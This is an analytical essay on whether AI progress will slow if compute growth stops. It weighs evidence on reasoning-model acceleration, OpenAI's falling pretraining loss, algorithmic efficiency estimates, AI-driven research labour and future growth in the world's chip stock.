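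Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. The data usually fit best with a separate trend for reasoning models, which started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at submitting code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

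The speed-up doesn't show that progress has stopped depending on compute. It came while developers were letting models compute for longer before answering and rapidly expanding post-training, which can't keep growing at that pace. Part of the speed-up may therefore be a one-time gain.

### What the fall in pretraining loss measures

OpenAI published more direct evidence on pre-training in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. To calculate log-perplexity, one takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower scores are better.

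overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. These scores mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

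OpenAI's chart shows dates but not training compute, so outsiders can't tell directly how much of the fall came from larger runs. A rough calculation suggests that it could be a lot. Suppose that ten times as much compute lowers log-perplexity by 10%, which is close to what early scaling laws found for ordinary text. GPT-6 Astra used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4, by current estimates, which would lower the score from 0.91 to

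0.91 × 0.9^(log₁₀ 45) = 0.76

The close match is partly luck. The 10% figure may not hold for OpenAI's test, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra could be off by a factor of ten, and a different model may have scored the 0.76. Better methods must also have contributed, so compute alone probably achieved less than this.

Under the same assumption, fivefold growth in compute would lower the score by about 0.06 a year. OpenAI improved at about a third of that rate until early 2026 and at more than twice that rate afterwards, which looks like a company catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows little pre-training progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

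gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes the case for catching up in more detail. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years while its computing capacity grew. Around March 2026 it finished a model that Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then have applied the accumulated improvements and used its spare capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. This seems the most likely explanation for much of the acceleration, and it would mean that the recent rate can't last.

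The measurement is also open to doubt. The test uses a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and newer models may do better on it because they have trained on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that using code instead of ordinary text made little difference to the main result.

Ivanov's main result, which is more relevant to a slowdown, is that among 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's general capability index rose about 6.9 points a year at a given level of log-perplexity. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (35% to 75%) came from something other than better pre-training. In an extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica,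 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

Kaplan likewise cautions that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems. But reinforcement learning uses compute too, so progress outside pre-training may still require more compute.

### Cheaper models and better models

The cost of running a model that can reach a given benchmark score has fallen even faster than training compute has grown. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate doesn't measure how quickly the best models improve or how much compute it takes to train them.

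Better algorithms are only one of several things that lower that cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of algorithmic progress, of about 2.8×, 3× and 4× a year. The 3× estimate comes from comparing the prices of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. If algorithms contribute 3× and hardware price-performance 1.49×, together they explain a factor of about 4.5 in the 13-fold fall. The remaining factor of about 2.9 could come from lower profit margins, better use of chips, and small models that learn from the outputs of large ones. This division is only approximate because the estimates cover different models and benchmarks.

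Someone has to train a large model before a small one can learn from it. If the largest runs stopped growing, the computing power needed for existing abilities could keep falling for some time, but that alone wouldn't produce new abilities. More efficient models help indirectly, because they let a developer run more experiments and reinforcement learning on the same chips.

### Do better algorithms need ever more compute?

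Researchers can test some improvements with very little compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with publicly known methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, or about seven hours on one H100. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

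Together, these gains come to about 1.9× a year, well below the estimates of around 3×. The comparison is loose, but we would expect such a gap if many improvements help large models more than small ones. Patel and Han argue that better designs were valuable mainly because they kept training from breaking down as models and clusters grew, which made larger runs possible. That kind of progress matters less if runs stop growing. Data work may not make up for this, since careful filtering probably helps large models less than small ones.

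Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a reported gain from better algorithms can depend partly on a larger training run. In the example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025. Its 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP but would have needed 10^26 with the old algorithms, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms might cut the compute needed by only a factor of 2.5.

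Davidson concludes that the bias is probably small if companies measure progress every few months. But even a small bias compounds over time, since a gain of 3.3× a year comes to about 400-fold over five years, and 2.5× a year to about 100-fold.

AI systems could also speed up research by doing more of it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that additional research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a matching increase in compute. If so, Whitfill and colleagues are wrong to treat experimental compute as the only driver of better algorithms. Davidson still thinks a compute shortage could hold research back later.

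The evidence for this doubling, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have expanded the same kind of training a year later, which would also explain the doubling.

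For AI research to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, each improvement would have to make the next one come faster. Whitfill and colleagues' appendix gives a rough idea of how strong this feedback must be. In the version of the model with researchers, labour accounts for about 67% of the research input, so doubling labour alone improves algorithms by a factor of

2^(0.95 × 0.67) = 1.55

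If doubling an algorithm's efficiency only doubled the amount of AI labour, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last and the feedback would fade. To sustain the feedback, each doubling in efficiency would have to roughly triple the amount of useful research labour. This could happen, since better algorithms can make AI researchers more skilled as well as more numerous, but the estimates of 0.95 and 0.67 are very uncertain. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would double or triple the pace of progress even without accelerating feedback.

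### What would keep growing anyway

If spending on AI chips stopped growing, the number of chips would still rise, because companies would keep buying new ones every year and most of the old ones would still work. Suppose that purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5× a year, that annual spending then stays constant, and that chips last six years.

| Price-performance after spending levels off | Growth in the world's AI computing power over five years |
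|---|---|
| Improves 1.49× a year | about 12-fold |
| Stops improving | about 3.6-fold |

In the second case, growth would end after five years, because companies would then retire as much computing power each year as they bought. If chips kept improving, total computing power would keep growing at close to the rate at which price-performance improves.

Developers could also shift some of their existing chips from experiments to the final training run. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their calculations that training takes a tenth of a developer's research compute. Raising that to half would allow a final run five times as large, equal to a full year of growth at the old pace. But experiments would fall from 90% of research compute to 50%, which in their model would eventually leave algorithms only 57% as efficient as they would otherwise have been. The result would be a one-time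 net gain of about 2.9-fold.

A company could instead move compute from serving users to research. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, so moving all of it would roughly double the compute for research, but it would also end the revenue that pays for the chips. During a long slowdown, moving compute from research to users might make more sense. If larger training runs no longer brought much improvement, developers could use less compute for training and more for running existing models, which could then serve more people or work longer on each problem.
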